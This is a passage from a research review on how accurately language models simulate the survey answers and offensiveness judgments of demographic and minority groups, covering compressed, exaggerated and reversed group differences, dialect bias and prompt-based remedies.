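| Predictions | Differences in circumstances reproduced (of 474) | Differences in attitudes reproduced (of 807) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, own profile | 76% | 22% |
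| Language models, shuffled profiles grouped by the label shown | 64% | 17% |
| Statistical model, own profile | 92% | 77% |

Language models' difficulty with differences in attitudes doesn't seem to be due only to those differences being smaller. Among real differences of 20 points or more, the median language model reproduced 92% of those in circumstances but only 34% of those in attitudes. The statistical model reproduced 99% and 94%, respectively.

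The researchers suggest that demographic labels predict people's circumstances better than their attitudes because savings and debts closely follow income, age and education, while attitudes vary widely within every group. A model will do well on questions about money even if all it has learned is that richer people own more shares. But such simulations are usually meant to capture attitudes, so the weaker predictions there are a problem for anyone who wants a minority group's opinions.

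The split was exploratory. The researchers sorted the questions by their wording and got the idea from comparing racial groups in the same data, so the result for race is not an independent test. But the models did better on questions about circumstances for all seven attributes the researchers examined, including age, education and marital status.

### Religion, ethnic origin and reversed differences

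Differences by religion and ethnic origin shrank the most. In the Pew data, the median model's ratio for differences between religious groups was 0.63 on questions about circumstances and zero on questions about attitudes. In the ISSP, where the questions concern national identity and citizenship, the median ratio for differences by ethnic origin was 0.01. For differences by household income, the ratio was 0.71.

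The models also reversed some differences between groups. In the Pew survey, Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but in seven of the eleven models' simulations, atheists were more likely to say this. In the ISSP, respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, but six models gave the opposite result.

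A reversed difference can mislead researchers more than a shrunken one. A researcher who finds no difference between simulated Catholics and atheists might look for better data, but a large difference in the wrong direction can seem plausible enough to publish.

Across all attributes, about one in nine of the clear differences that the models produced were in the wrong direction. The share was about a quarter for religious affiliation in the Pew data and almost half for ethnic origin in the ISSP. However, two small models, OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, produced more than half of the reversals in the Pew data. GPT-6.1 Terra's main fault in that data was missing real differences, and it reversed fewer than 1% of them.

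Evidence from Europe is also more favorable to recent models. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) trained an open model on more than 12 million published group-level results from about 40 countries. The model predicted the direction of group differences correctly 84% of the time on opinion surveys of the kinds it had seen in training, and Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did about equally well. A statistical model based on demographics scored 77%. These scores don't measure the size of the differences, though, so a simulation could score well while shrinking every difference to a fifth of its real size.

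The poor results for religion and ethnic origin also raise a privacy issue. European data protection law treats both as specially sensitive. Four demographic facts plus the eight answers in a prompt singled out 90% of the respondents in the public Pew file. Wang, Shan and Ku point out that people whose religion or ethnic origin goes into the prompt disclose some of their most sensitive information but get some of the least faithful portrayals.

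### Exaggerated differences in Pew's synthetic polls

Pew Research Center found the opposite error on many questions when it used Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate digital twins of its panelists. The twins answered three surveys that real panelists had taken between January and April 2026. The last two columns below are calculated from Pew's percentages.

| Opinion or behavior | Groups compared | Real percentages | Simulated percentages | Real difference | Simulated difference |
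|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to follow the World Cup | Hispanic and non-Hispanic adults | 42 and 25 | 97 and 22 | 17 | 75 |
| Billionaires are a bad thing for the country | Democrats and Republicans | 45 and 14 | 86 and 9 | 31 | 77 |
| Favorable view of Israel | Republicans and Democrats | 58 and 17 | 95 and 22 | 41 | 73 |

The ratios are 4.4, 2.5 and 1.8. In each case, the simulation was within 5 points of the real figure for one group, and nearly all the error came from making the other group close to unanimous. Of the real Hispanic adults, 48% said they were unlikely to follow the World Cup, compared with 2% of the simulated ones.

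The twins also overstated how much Hispanic adults care about Spanish classes. In the simulation, 72% called it extremely important for schools to offer them, compared with 32% in the real survey. Pew describes these results as stereotyping. Pew chose the examples to illustrate a problem, so the ratios in the table may be larger than those on a typical question.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, looked for exaggeration systematically. They gave four models demographic profiles from two large surveys, the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in their data. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama 3. The study uses the statistic η² (eta squared) to measure how much people's answers depend on their group:

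η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

A value of 0 means that knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer, and 1 means that it determines the answer completely. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. For opinions on whether men should work while women look after the home, they explained about 10% of the real variation and 60% to 69% of the simulated variation.

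Chen and colleagues also looked at how these errors would affect a company or campaign that wants to know which group holds an opinion most strongly. They took the difference between the highest and lowest groups on each question. When Sonnet gave single answers, the median difference was 2.3 times its real size in the American data and 2.5 times in the international data. The wrong group came out highest in 50% of American comparisons and 72% of international ones. The gap between education groups on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people was less than 5 points in reality and 74 points in the simulation.

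The typical exaggeration is less certain than these examples suggest. Chen and colleagues estimated the human figures from tens of thousands of people but had only about 100 simulated respondents per question, and chance differences between groups inflate η² in small samples. Even if answers were unrelated to politics, η² would average about (7 − 1)/(99 − 1), or 6%, with seven political categories and 99 respondents. In the American data, the median excess over the human value ranged from 2.6 to 10.4 percentage points, so part of it may come from the small samples. Small samples also inflate the difference between the highest and lowest groups.

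Chance cannot explain a rise from 1.5% to 67%, or a difference of 74 points between education groups. But in the American data, η² covers only three of the ten questions, because the other seven have answers without a natural order. A second measure that works for all ten also showed exaggeration, and for Sonnet the exaggeration was statistically significant in 22 of 40 comparisons.

### How both errors can occur

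These studies used different models, questions and measures, and each difference can affect whether a simulation appears to compress or exaggerate.

Wang, Shan and Ku calculated ratios only for groups that really differ by at least 5 points, so their median leaves out cases where two groups agree but a simulation puts them, for example, 50 points apart. Chen and colleagues included such cases, and found that in 28% of Sonnet's international comparisons the simulated difference was at least 25 points when the real one was no more than 10.

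So does the measure. Because η² compares differences between groups with variety inside them, it rises when a model loses variety, even if the groups also move closer together. In this invented example, two equally large groups rate a policy from 1 to 5:

| | Real people | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, group A | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Average rating, group B | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.2 |
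| Standard deviation within each group | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| η² | 1.7% | 20% |

The simulation has halved the difference between the groups, but group membership now explains more than ten times as much of the variation. A study could therefore report that the same answers shrink or exaggerate group differences, depending on which measure it used. The choice of measure cannot explain all of Chen's results, because the differences in percentage points were often too large as well.

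How a researcher turns probabilities into answers can have an even larger effect. Suppose real support for a policy is 40% in group A and 60% in group B, and a model assigns every member of A a 45% probability of supporting it and every member of B 55%. Averaging the probabilities gives a difference of 10 points, half the real one. Recording only each person's more probable answer gives 0% support in A and 100% in B, a difference five times the real one.

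Wang, Shan and Ku averaged probabilities, while Pew's twins each gave one answer. Single answers don't always exaggerate the difference between groups. If the software picks each answer at random according to the probabilities, 45% of group A and 55% of group B will support the policy on average, and the difference stays at 10 points. The difference is exaggerated only when something favors the most probable answer, such as a low temperature or reasoning that leads the model to the same conclusion each time.

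Pew Research Center's results look like the second case, since 47% of the questions in its synthetic polls had at least one option that no twin chose, which never happened with the real panelists. But in Chen's benchmark, asking for probabilities instead of one answer didn't reliably reduce exaggeration. On the American questions, the median excess in η² rose from 0.081 to 0.104 for Sonnet and from 0.048 to 0.059 for Haiku, but fell from 0.051 to 0.031 for the larger Llama model.

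How much models exaggerate probably also depends on which labels are in the prompt. The 15 facts in Wang, Shan and Ku's profiles leave out party and political ideology, which produced some of the largest exaggerations in the other two studies. Models may exaggerate most where a label has a strong popular association with the topic, such as Hispanic people with football or Democrats with hostility to billionaires. Few texts connect being Catholic with a position on government pensions, so a model has less to exaggerate. Consistent with this idea, *Tastes without distinction* (2026) found that simulated respondents caricatured the links between people's tastes and their gender or race, and revived outdated links between taste and class.

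Party labels don't always lead to exaggeration, though. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found that the model pulled every party group towards an even split. The error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but only 6.6 for the whole sample. Pew's digital twins did roughly the reverse, making each party nearly unanimous. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulations fail, but that wouldn't explain why they fail in this direction.

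The best evidence that topic matters comes from *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), which compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada on seven topics, including health, crime, employment and politics. The same models shrank differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. They also rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most.

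Ratto's results partly conflict with the finding that models preserve group differences in circumstances. The models in this study erased group differences in access to services and other lived experiences, which are circumstances rather than opinions. The circumstances in the Pew data were nearly all financial, and income or education predicts a person's savings more directly than it predicts their access to services. The finding may therefore apply mainly to money.

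### Less accurate than one average for every group

Ratto also compared the simulations with a baseline that gives every group the survey's overall average answer. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than this baseline.

This result doesn't by itself show that the models got the differences wrong. Suppose again that 50% of a majority and 70% of a minority support a policy, and that the minority makes up a tenth of the sample. The survey average is 52%, which is off by 2 points for the majority and 18 for the minority, or 10 on average. A model that gives 35% and 55% gets the 20-point difference exactly right but misses both groups by 15 points. The survey average has a smaller average error, even though it contains no information about how the groups differ.

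The survey average is also available only after someone has run the survey. But the comparison matters for anyone who has an overall result and wants to have a model break it down by group. On Ratto's evidence, the breakdown would on average be worse than assuming every group thinks the same.

A model's overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error it makes. *Population Fidelity* (2026) describes three simulated populations that each match a survey's overall results exactly and have nearly identical accuracy. In the first, every group gives the same answers. In the second, the differences between groups are exaggerated, and in the third they are the right size but attached to the wrong groups. A researcher who wants to describe a minority therefore needs to compare that group's simulated answers with its real ones.

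### Whether small samples make minority errors look larger

Errors are often larger for minority groups, but surveys also include fewer members of these groups, so the human figures are less certain. Even a perfect simulation would appear wrong if the human sample was unusual by chance. With 20 respondents and true support of 50%, the sample's result would be off by about 9 points on average.

Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes errors that average about 10 points for subgroups and reach 30 points for the smallest. If the smallest subgroups contained only a few dozen people, sampling noise could account for a noticeable part of the 30-point error.

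Sampling noise is a much less likely explanation for Pew's results. The simulation's average error was 12.5 points for White adults and 15.1 for Black adults. Pew's table does not include the size of each group, but a rough calculation shows how small the Black sample would have to be for noise to explain the gap. If the simulation were equally accurate for both groups and its errors followed a bell curve, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 10.6 points to raise the average error to 15.1. That corresponds to an effective sample of about 22 people. With 200 people, noise would raise the average error to only about 12.8.

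The ranking of the groups by error also doesn't fit this explanation. Asian Americans are a smaller share of the population than Black Americans, but the average error for them was lower, at 13.5 points. The error was highest for Republicans, who make up nearly half the country when Pew includes people who lean towards the party.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) randomly split the real respondents into two halves 1,000 times. The two halves ranked the questions almost identically by average answer, with a correlation of 0.98, so sampling noise could not explain why the simulated ranking was different. Running the same check separately for each group would show how much of a minority's higher error comes from the size of its sample.

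Wang, Shan and Ku reduced the problem by requiring at least 30 valid answers from each group and leaving out differences that chance could explain. The second step creates a smaller bias, because a difference between small groups is more likely to be included when chance has made it look larger. A simulation that reproduced the true difference would then appear to shrink it. But the statistical model was compared on the same selected differences, and the differences it produced were still 0.74 times the size of those in the Pew data, so selection cannot explain a ratio of 0.21.

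### Which groups fare worst

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's synthetic polls were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. The table shows the average error in percentage points for each survey. Each party group includes people who lean towards that party.

| Group | January | March | April | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 15.1 | 16.6 | 16.4 | 16.1 |
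| Black | 14.1 | 18.5 | 12.7 | 15.1 |
| Hispanic | 12.7 | 16.8 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Democrats | 12.2 | 16.7 | 11.9 | 13.6 |
| Asian | 12.5 | 16.1 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| White | 11.7 | 14.1 | 11.6 | 12.5 |

The error was higher for every racial minority than for White adults in every survey, but the size of the gap depended on the questions. In March, when the survey covered international affairs and tested factual knowledge, the error for Black adults was 4.4 points higher than for White adults and also higher than for Republicans. In April, when the survey covered presidential approval, Iran and sleep, the gap between Black and White adults was 1.1 points. The error also varied with education, averaging 13.6 points for people who had not gone beyond high school and 11.9 for college graduates.

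Ratto's study supports the general pattern. Across all its questions, the models were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. Not all of these groups are small, so disadvantage may describe the pattern better than minority status.

Neither large American party is a small or generally disadvantaged group, but other studies also find political groups hard to simulate. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, models correctly predicted which questions would divide people, and in which direction, for three of the four characteristics tested, but not for ideology. In an earlier pilot, the simulation got the direction of ideological differences right on only 12 of 32 questions, fewer than expected from guessing. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) likewise found party affiliation especially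 difficult when models had to rely on knowledge from their training.

In *Necessary for What?*, the eleven models together reproduced 46% of the differences between racial groups on questions about attitudes, more than for income (42%), age (23%) or religious affiliation (18%). Missing the difference between Black and White respondents on inequality is still a failure.

The groups that models simulate least accurately also vary by country. A study by Andrés Abeliuk, Vanessa Gaete and Naim Bro compared simulated and real survey answers in the United States and Chile. El Mostrador's *Sesgos en la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the largest gaps in the United States followed race and political identity, while in Chile the models were less accurate for women, older people, religious people and those with less education. Women and religious people are not minorities in Chile. Testing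 a simulation on Black Americans therefore doesn't show which groups it may misrepresent in other countries.

Hardly any comparable evidence exists for the smallest minorities, because an ordinary poll includes fewer than 30 members of such a group, the minimum that Wang, Shan and Ku required. The profiles in their study omit disability, and Pew's table has no row for non-binary people. A researcher who simulates such groups usually cannot tell whether the model has shrunk, exaggerated or reversed the groups' differences from everyone else.

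## Simulating minority judgments of toxic and offensive language

To build content filters, developers need many comments labeled as toxic or harmless, and they increasingly get these labels from language models. Developers who have too few annotators from a minority group can prompt a model to judge comments as that group's members would. Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal on this kind of task, but the group members and outsiders in their study judged the messages almost alike. Larger tests have since compared models with annotators from several groups, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

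### Why annotators disagree

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) mentions honest mistakes, deliberately bad answers and individual preferences as causes of disagreement between annotators. Ratings can also differ between social groups, most clearly when a text concerns the annotator's own identity, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments.

Annotators often agree little about what is toxic. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree completely and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Alpha was 0.13 for forum comments rated on a five-level toxicity scale. It was only 0.59 for tweets labeled for racism and sexism, the dataset with the most agreement.

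Group membership explains only a small part of this. POPQUORN is a dataset of ratings by a demographically representative sample of Americans, who scored Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports average ratings of 2.10 for Black annotators, 1.91 for Asian annotators and 1.87 for White annotators. The averages for men and women differed by only 0.01. The racial averages don't all cover the same comments, because a third of the 1,500 comments had no Black rater.

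### How a majority vote erases a minority's judgment

Datasets usually give each comment a single label, often by majority vote. Suppose 100 people judge a comment that insults a minority, and 10 of them belong to that minority. Eight of those 10 find the comment toxic, but only 18 of the other 90 do. Since only 26 of the 100 find it toxic, a majority vote labels it harmless, and a filter trained on that label gets no information about the minority's objection.

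Most comments have far fewer annotators than that. The forum comments in Beck's study had five each, and 13% of the annotators were Black. If annotators were assigned at random, fewer than 2% of comments would have a Black majority. So if every Black annotator objected to a comment and nobody else did, the label would still almost always be "not toxic". Some datasets leave out the most disputed items. One collection of political tweets excludes every tweet on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed.

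An average rating keeps more information than a vote, but it can still hide a disagreement. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, give the example of a Reddit comment attacking male politicians who restrict what women can do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was:

| Rating | Men | Women | Llama 70B as a man | Llama 70B as a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
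| 1 (not offensive at all) | 0 | 2 | 12% | 84% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 28% | 2% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 13% | 1% |
| 5 (very offensive) | 0 | 1 | 1% | 0% |

Both groups average 2.5, but the men chose the middle of the scale, while the women ranged from one end to the other. The model's simulated woman almost always finds the comment inoffensive, which leaves out the woman who found it very offensive. Four people are too few to show what men or women think in general.

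Prompting a model to answer as a person with a particular identity seems like a cheap way to recover the minority judgments that majority votes and averages hide, without collecting personal data from annotators. Beck and colleagues, for instance, asked models how a person of a given gender, race, age, education and political affiliation would rate a comment's toxicity.

### Whether naming an identity improves the labels

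Beck and colleagues tested 17 models on seven datasets covering toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and stance (whether a text supports or opposes something). For each text, they prompted each model with five profiles and compared its majority answer with its answer without a profile.

The profiles changed many labels, in extreme cases more than 80% of a model's labels. But no text's label changed in every model, and models whose labels changed more did not become more accurate. For the two best models, adding profiles raised accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points on toxicity and sentiment, and lowered it by 1 to 5 points on stance. Paraphrasing the instruction alone changed up to 35% of one model's labels.

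Better accuracy doesn't prove that a model has adopted anyone's perspective. Only two of the datasets came with their annotators' profiles, so Beck and colleagues used profiles from one of these for the other five. Labels improved on some of those five too, even though the profiles described people who had never rated the texts. Combining five answers may have helped regardless of whose profiles the researchers used.

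When the researchers gave the two best models an annotator's real profile and asked for that person's label, accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points but stayed below 50%. More promisingly, comparing the answers that Google's open model Flan-T5 gave for different profiles showed moderately well which texts would divide people. A developer could use this to decide which comments need more human annotators, even if the model can't supply their judgments.

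Sun and colleagues tested whether naming a group in the prompt brings a model's ratings closer to that group's. They asked nine models to rate POPQUORN's Reddit comments for offensiveness and its emails for politeness, first as "a person" and then as a Black, White or Asian person would. For each text, they measured how far the model's rating was from the average rating of the group's annotators.

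When the prompt didn't specify an identity, all nine models rated politeness more like White annotators than like Black or Asian annotators. On offensiveness, six models were significantly closer to White annotators than to Black annotators, and one was closer to Black annotators. Some of this gap may be noise, because fewer Black annotators rated each text.

Noise in the human averages matters less when comparing a model's error with and without the identity, because both errors are measured against the same ratings. The table counts the models whose error changed significantly.

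| Identity named | Offensiveness: error fell | Offensiveness: error rose | Politeness: error fell | Politeness: error rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Black | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Asian | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Naming the identity in the prompt improved the models' offensiveness ratings most reliably for White people, whom the models already matched best. Some of the gains for Black people are doubtful. GPT-3.5 improved, but it gave no valid rating for 71% of the comments when the prompt named a Black person, compared with 23% for a White person and 1% with no identity, so its improvement reflects only the comments it rated. GPT-4 always answered, and naming a Black person did not significantly change its error on offensiveness.

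### A push in one direction

Occhipinti and colleagues compared models with each group's full distribution of ratings. They tested 23 open models on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, using 43,402 judgments by 971 annotators. Eleven of the models came in two versions, a pretrained base version and one further trained to follow instructions.

Their score is based on how much probability would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn the model's distribution into the group's. They divide this distance by four steps, the largest possible, and subtract the result from 1. In the example above, the simulated woman is 1.3 steps away from the real women, so the score is 1 − 1.3/4, or about 0.67.

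For the instruction-trained versions, adding a profile had almost no effect on average, but the match improved slightly for White people and men and got worse for Black people, Asian people and women. The losses were largest on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.087 for Black women. A drop of 0.074 is equivalent to moving 30% of the model's probability one step further from the group's ratings.

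The models often overestimated how easily a named group was offended. The following differences are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.25 is one step on the five-point scale.

| Difference in offensiveness ratings | Annotators | Instruction-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | 0.070 | 0.106 |
| Women minus men | −0.003 | 0.043 |

The models exaggerated the racial difference by about half and created a gender difference where there was practically none. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, but giving the models an Asian profile raised their ratings.

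Profiles improved the base models' match for every group. Occhipinti and colleagues explain that base models overestimated offensiveness and profiles tended to lower their ratings, which brought them closer to everyone's. In the instruction-trained models, profiles tended to raise the ratings and move them further away. Across models and profiles, the more a profile raised the offensiveness rating, the worse the match became (correlation −0.93). Profiles thus helped when they happened to correct a model's general error, whether or not the model knew anything about the group. This explanation is simpler than supposing that instruction training destroyed an ability to represent minorities.

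### Training on groups or on individuals

Models might do better if they learned from annotators' labels instead of relying on associations from pretraining. Orlikowski and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. The model had to predict the label that a particular person gave to a particular text. The researchers compared four kinds of input:

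- the text alone
- the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education
- the text and an arbitrary number identifying the annotator
- the text, the demographic facts and the number

When the test contained new texts but annotators the model had seen in training, adding demographics improved the predictions a little. Adding each annotator's ID number improved them much more, and once the model had the number, the demographics made no substantial difference. The number only lets the model learn how a particular annotator tends to rate, for example that annotator 72 rarely finds anything offensive, and carries no information about that person's background.

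The researchers then tested the model on people whose labels it had never seen. The number could no longer help, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how groups judge texts. Adding demographics gave almost no improvement over using the text alone.

The small gain for annotators who were also in the training data came mostly from people with a unique combination of attributes. If only one of these annotators is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. The model can then learn her rating habits and appear to have learned about Hispanic women.

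Demographics may still affect what people find offensive. The datasets contained general texts, and identity may have a larger effect on judgments of comments that target a group. A model of this size may also miss weak patterns that a larger one would find. But to predict how a particular minority annotator will judge new comments, a developer would do better with some of that person's earlier labels than with a demographic profile. Training on survey data from whole groups is a separate method with a different target.

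### Names and dialects as hidden identity cues

Labels can still be biased when the prompt leaves out identities, because the text itself can suggest who wrote it or whom it describes. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on more than 4 million yes-or-no judgments.

In one experiment, Törnberg inserted names associated with different ethnic groups into 211 short biographies and left everything else unchanged. Eighteen of the 19 models called people with Black names aggressive more often than people with White names, but the difference averaged 1.2 percentage points and was statistically significant in only one model. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable, by 3.1 points on average. He suspects that developers overcorrected a well-known form of bias.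 An audit that tested only names and hiring would therefore miss the stereotypes that remained.

Dialect had much larger effects. Törnberg wrote 35 texts in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The table shows how much more or less often the models answered yes for the African American version than for the Standard American English version.

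| Judgment | Average difference in percentage points | Models with a difference in this direction (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 |

The result for professional tone may only reflect which dialect American offices expect. That explanation doesn't apply to toxicity, because the two messages in each pair have the same meaning. However, the toxicity comparison uses only 20 pairs. The study also has no human annotators, so it cannot show whether the models are more biased than people.

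A filter built on such labels could remove more of Black users' harmless messages. Instructing the model to judge as a Black person might not prevent this, because that instruction tended to raise its offensiveness ratings.

### Estimating how many members would object

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for using models. In that study, models estimated how a group would judge something instead of answering as one of its members, an approach called perspective-taking. For example, a model estimated what percentage of women would find a comment toxic.

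The target is the group mean, the average judgment of everyone in the group:

f*(x, g) = E[Y(x)]

Here x is the comment, g is the group, and Y(x) is the judgment of a randomly chosen member of g. If a judgment is coded 1 for toxic and 0 otherwise, the group mean is the share of members who find the comment toxic.

Suppose that share is 30%. One member's label is either 1 or 0, so it differs from the group mean by 0.7 or 0.3. Its average squared error is 0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21. A model that answers 50% has a squared error of (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04, about the same as the average squared error from averaging the labels of five randomly chosen members, which is 0.21/5 = 0.042.

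Amin and colleagues divide the expected squared error of an average of k estimates into three parts:

error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

- μ is the bias, the amount by which the estimates are too high or too low on average.
- V is the variance of a single estimate around that average.
- γ is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. If everyone makes the same mistake, averaging cannot remove it.

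Only the last part shrinks as more people or model runs contribute. The table applies the formula to the comment that 30% find toxic, using invented values for the people who estimate that share.

| Source | μ | V | γ | Error of one | Error of five averaged | Error of a very large number averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own labels | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.042 | 0 |
| People estimating the share | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.070 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
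| Model that always says 50% | 0.20 | 0 | – | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The model has the largest bias but still has a lower error than any single person because its answer doesn't vary. Running it again doesn't reduce its error, while asking more group members eventually brings their combined error close to zero. A model's advantage is therefore greatest when a developer can afford only a few annotators.

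A small squared error can still lead to a wrong decision. If 30% of a group find a comment toxic, an estimate of 50% is at the threshold for calling it toxic by majority. A majority vote of five randomly chosen members would correctly judge it not toxic about 84% of the time. An estimate of 10% has the same squared error and gives the right verdict, but it omits two thirds of the members who object.

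### Comparing models with members of the group

Amin and colleagues tested this with 120 online comments. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people labeled each comment for themselves, and the share of each group who found it toxic served as the correct answer. Other people estimated these shares, either for their own group (in-group) or for another (out-group). The models also estimated these shares.

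For all three groups, a single estimate from any of the three GPT models in the main comparison was more accurate than one person's, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. People tended to underestimate how many would object. Some of the other models tested, however, did worse than people.

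People predicted the other gender's judgments less accurately than their own gender's, and the gap was larger for women than for men. Amin and colleagues suggest that two biases reinforce each other. For example, a man may know few women who are sensitive to harassment and also apply his own higher threshold. If each bias lowers his estimate by 0.1, the total squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, twice the 0.02 they would contribute separately. A model has no gender to project, and its accuracy varied less between groups. But the study did not measure the two biases separately, and the explanation uses the case of men predicting women, where the gap was smaller.

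### How reasoning can make the estimate worse

Writing out a chain of reasoning before answering often made models' estimates less accurate, especially for non-binary people. For example, when a comment contained the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned that the insult targeted men and not non-binary people. It estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find the comment toxic, but 89% did.

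Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift, meaning that the model stops estimating how people would react and instead checks whether the comment meets a definition of toxicity. The non-binary annotators may have objected to the hostile tone whether or not the comment was about them.

In the models examined, the drift mostly lowered the estimates, so it improved the ones that had been too high. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B put the average share at 79%, when the real average was 63%, and reasoning made it more accurate. Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano started at 61% and 59%, and reasoning made them less accurate. The explanation is based on a preliminary reading of the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that determines their answers.

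### Small and intersectional groups

Amin and colleagues expect people to remain better than models at judging small, close-knit or highly specific groups, because models have learned little about these groups or mostly stereotypes. They tested this on 350 chatbot conversations that about 100 people had rated for safety. All 16 models became less accurate as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black and Latina women. Errors were also generally larger for less common racial groups.

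Part of this increase may be sampling noise, since only a few of the roughly 100 raters would belong to the narrowest group. The error also didn't always grow as the group narrowed. Several models were more accurate for Generation Z men with no more than a high school education than for Generation Z as a whole.

The researchers also tested whether the estimates captured differences between groups. For each comment, they subtracted the share of one group who found it toxic from the share of another, then correlated these real differences with the estimated ones. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for human in-group estimates but only 0.05 to 0.08 for three of the models, including GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning setting. For men and women, the best models did about as well as people. Neither people nor models could predict the differences between women and non-binary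 people, who mostly agreed.

A model can therefore have a small error for non-binary people even if it can't predict how their judgments differ from men's. Almost everyone finds some comments vile and others harmless, so a model can estimate a group's judgments fairly accurately from what offends people in general. Developers most need a minority's labels for the comments that the group judges differently, and the squared error averaged over all comments is a poor measure of accuracy on those.

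### A group's average and its members' judgments

The favorable and unfavorable results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Amin and colleagues compared a model with a few people, whose individual answers vary widely. Sun's and Occhipinti's teams compared a model's answers with and without an identity in the prompt. A model can estimate the average Black rating more accurately than one Black annotator does, and still become less accurate when the prompt tells it to answer as a Black person.

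The form of the answer also matters. Sun's models had to choose a whole number from 1 to 5, although Black and White annotators' average offensiveness ratings differed by only about 0.2. To reproduce that difference, a model would have to raise its rating by one point on only about one comment in five. A percentage can express a small difference directly. Amin's study also used newer and often larger models, which may account for some of its better results.

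Estimating a group's average is easier than reproducing its members' judgments. If a model correctly estimates that 30% of a group find a comment toxic, a developer can at least avoid recording the group as unanimous. But the developer still wouldn't know which members object, why, or whether the same people objected to the previous comment. Orlikowski's results suggest that such patterns in a person's judgments best predict their next label, and a model can learn these patterns only from labels that people have given.

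## What better prompts, richer data and further training change

Collecting judgments from members of a minority costs money, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to improve simulated answers. The cheapest methods change the wording of the prompt or how software turns a model's probabilities into answers. More expensive methods give the model a long account of each person or train it further on real people's answers.

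### Names and interview-style prompts

People put their names on their writing far more often than they put identity labels on it, so Wang and colleagues tried full names in place of labels such as "Black man". They used two names each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, choosing names associated with one group in American census data and avoiding those of famous people.

The names often brought Black personas' answers closer to those of Black participants, both on living with the identity and on politics, though there were exceptions, such as Llama-2's answers as Black men. Even the closer answers didn't match the participants' own. Names helped White personas less.

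This remedy relies on names, so it can't be used for the groups that need it most, non-binary people and people with impaired vision. Names seldom reveal age or disability, and no name reliably marks someone as non-binary.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compared names with other ways of writing the prompt, mainly to see which ones reduce caricature. The researchers combined three ways of assigning the role with three ways of signaling identity:

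- The prompt told the model that it was the person, told it to think of such a person, or opened with an interview in which the persona had just stated their race and gender.
- The identity appeared as a plain label ("a Hispanic woman"), as an entry on a form ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only through a title and surname ("Ms. Hernandez").

Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender. In all five, names and the interview format produced the fewest words that set a group apart. Both also tended to make a group's self-descriptions more varied, except in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

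The format of the prompt strongly affected which language OLMo 2 32B used for Hispanic personas. When an English prompt told the model to think of a Hispanic person, it wrote 98.8% of the self-descriptions in a language other than English. In the interview format, it wrote all of them in English.

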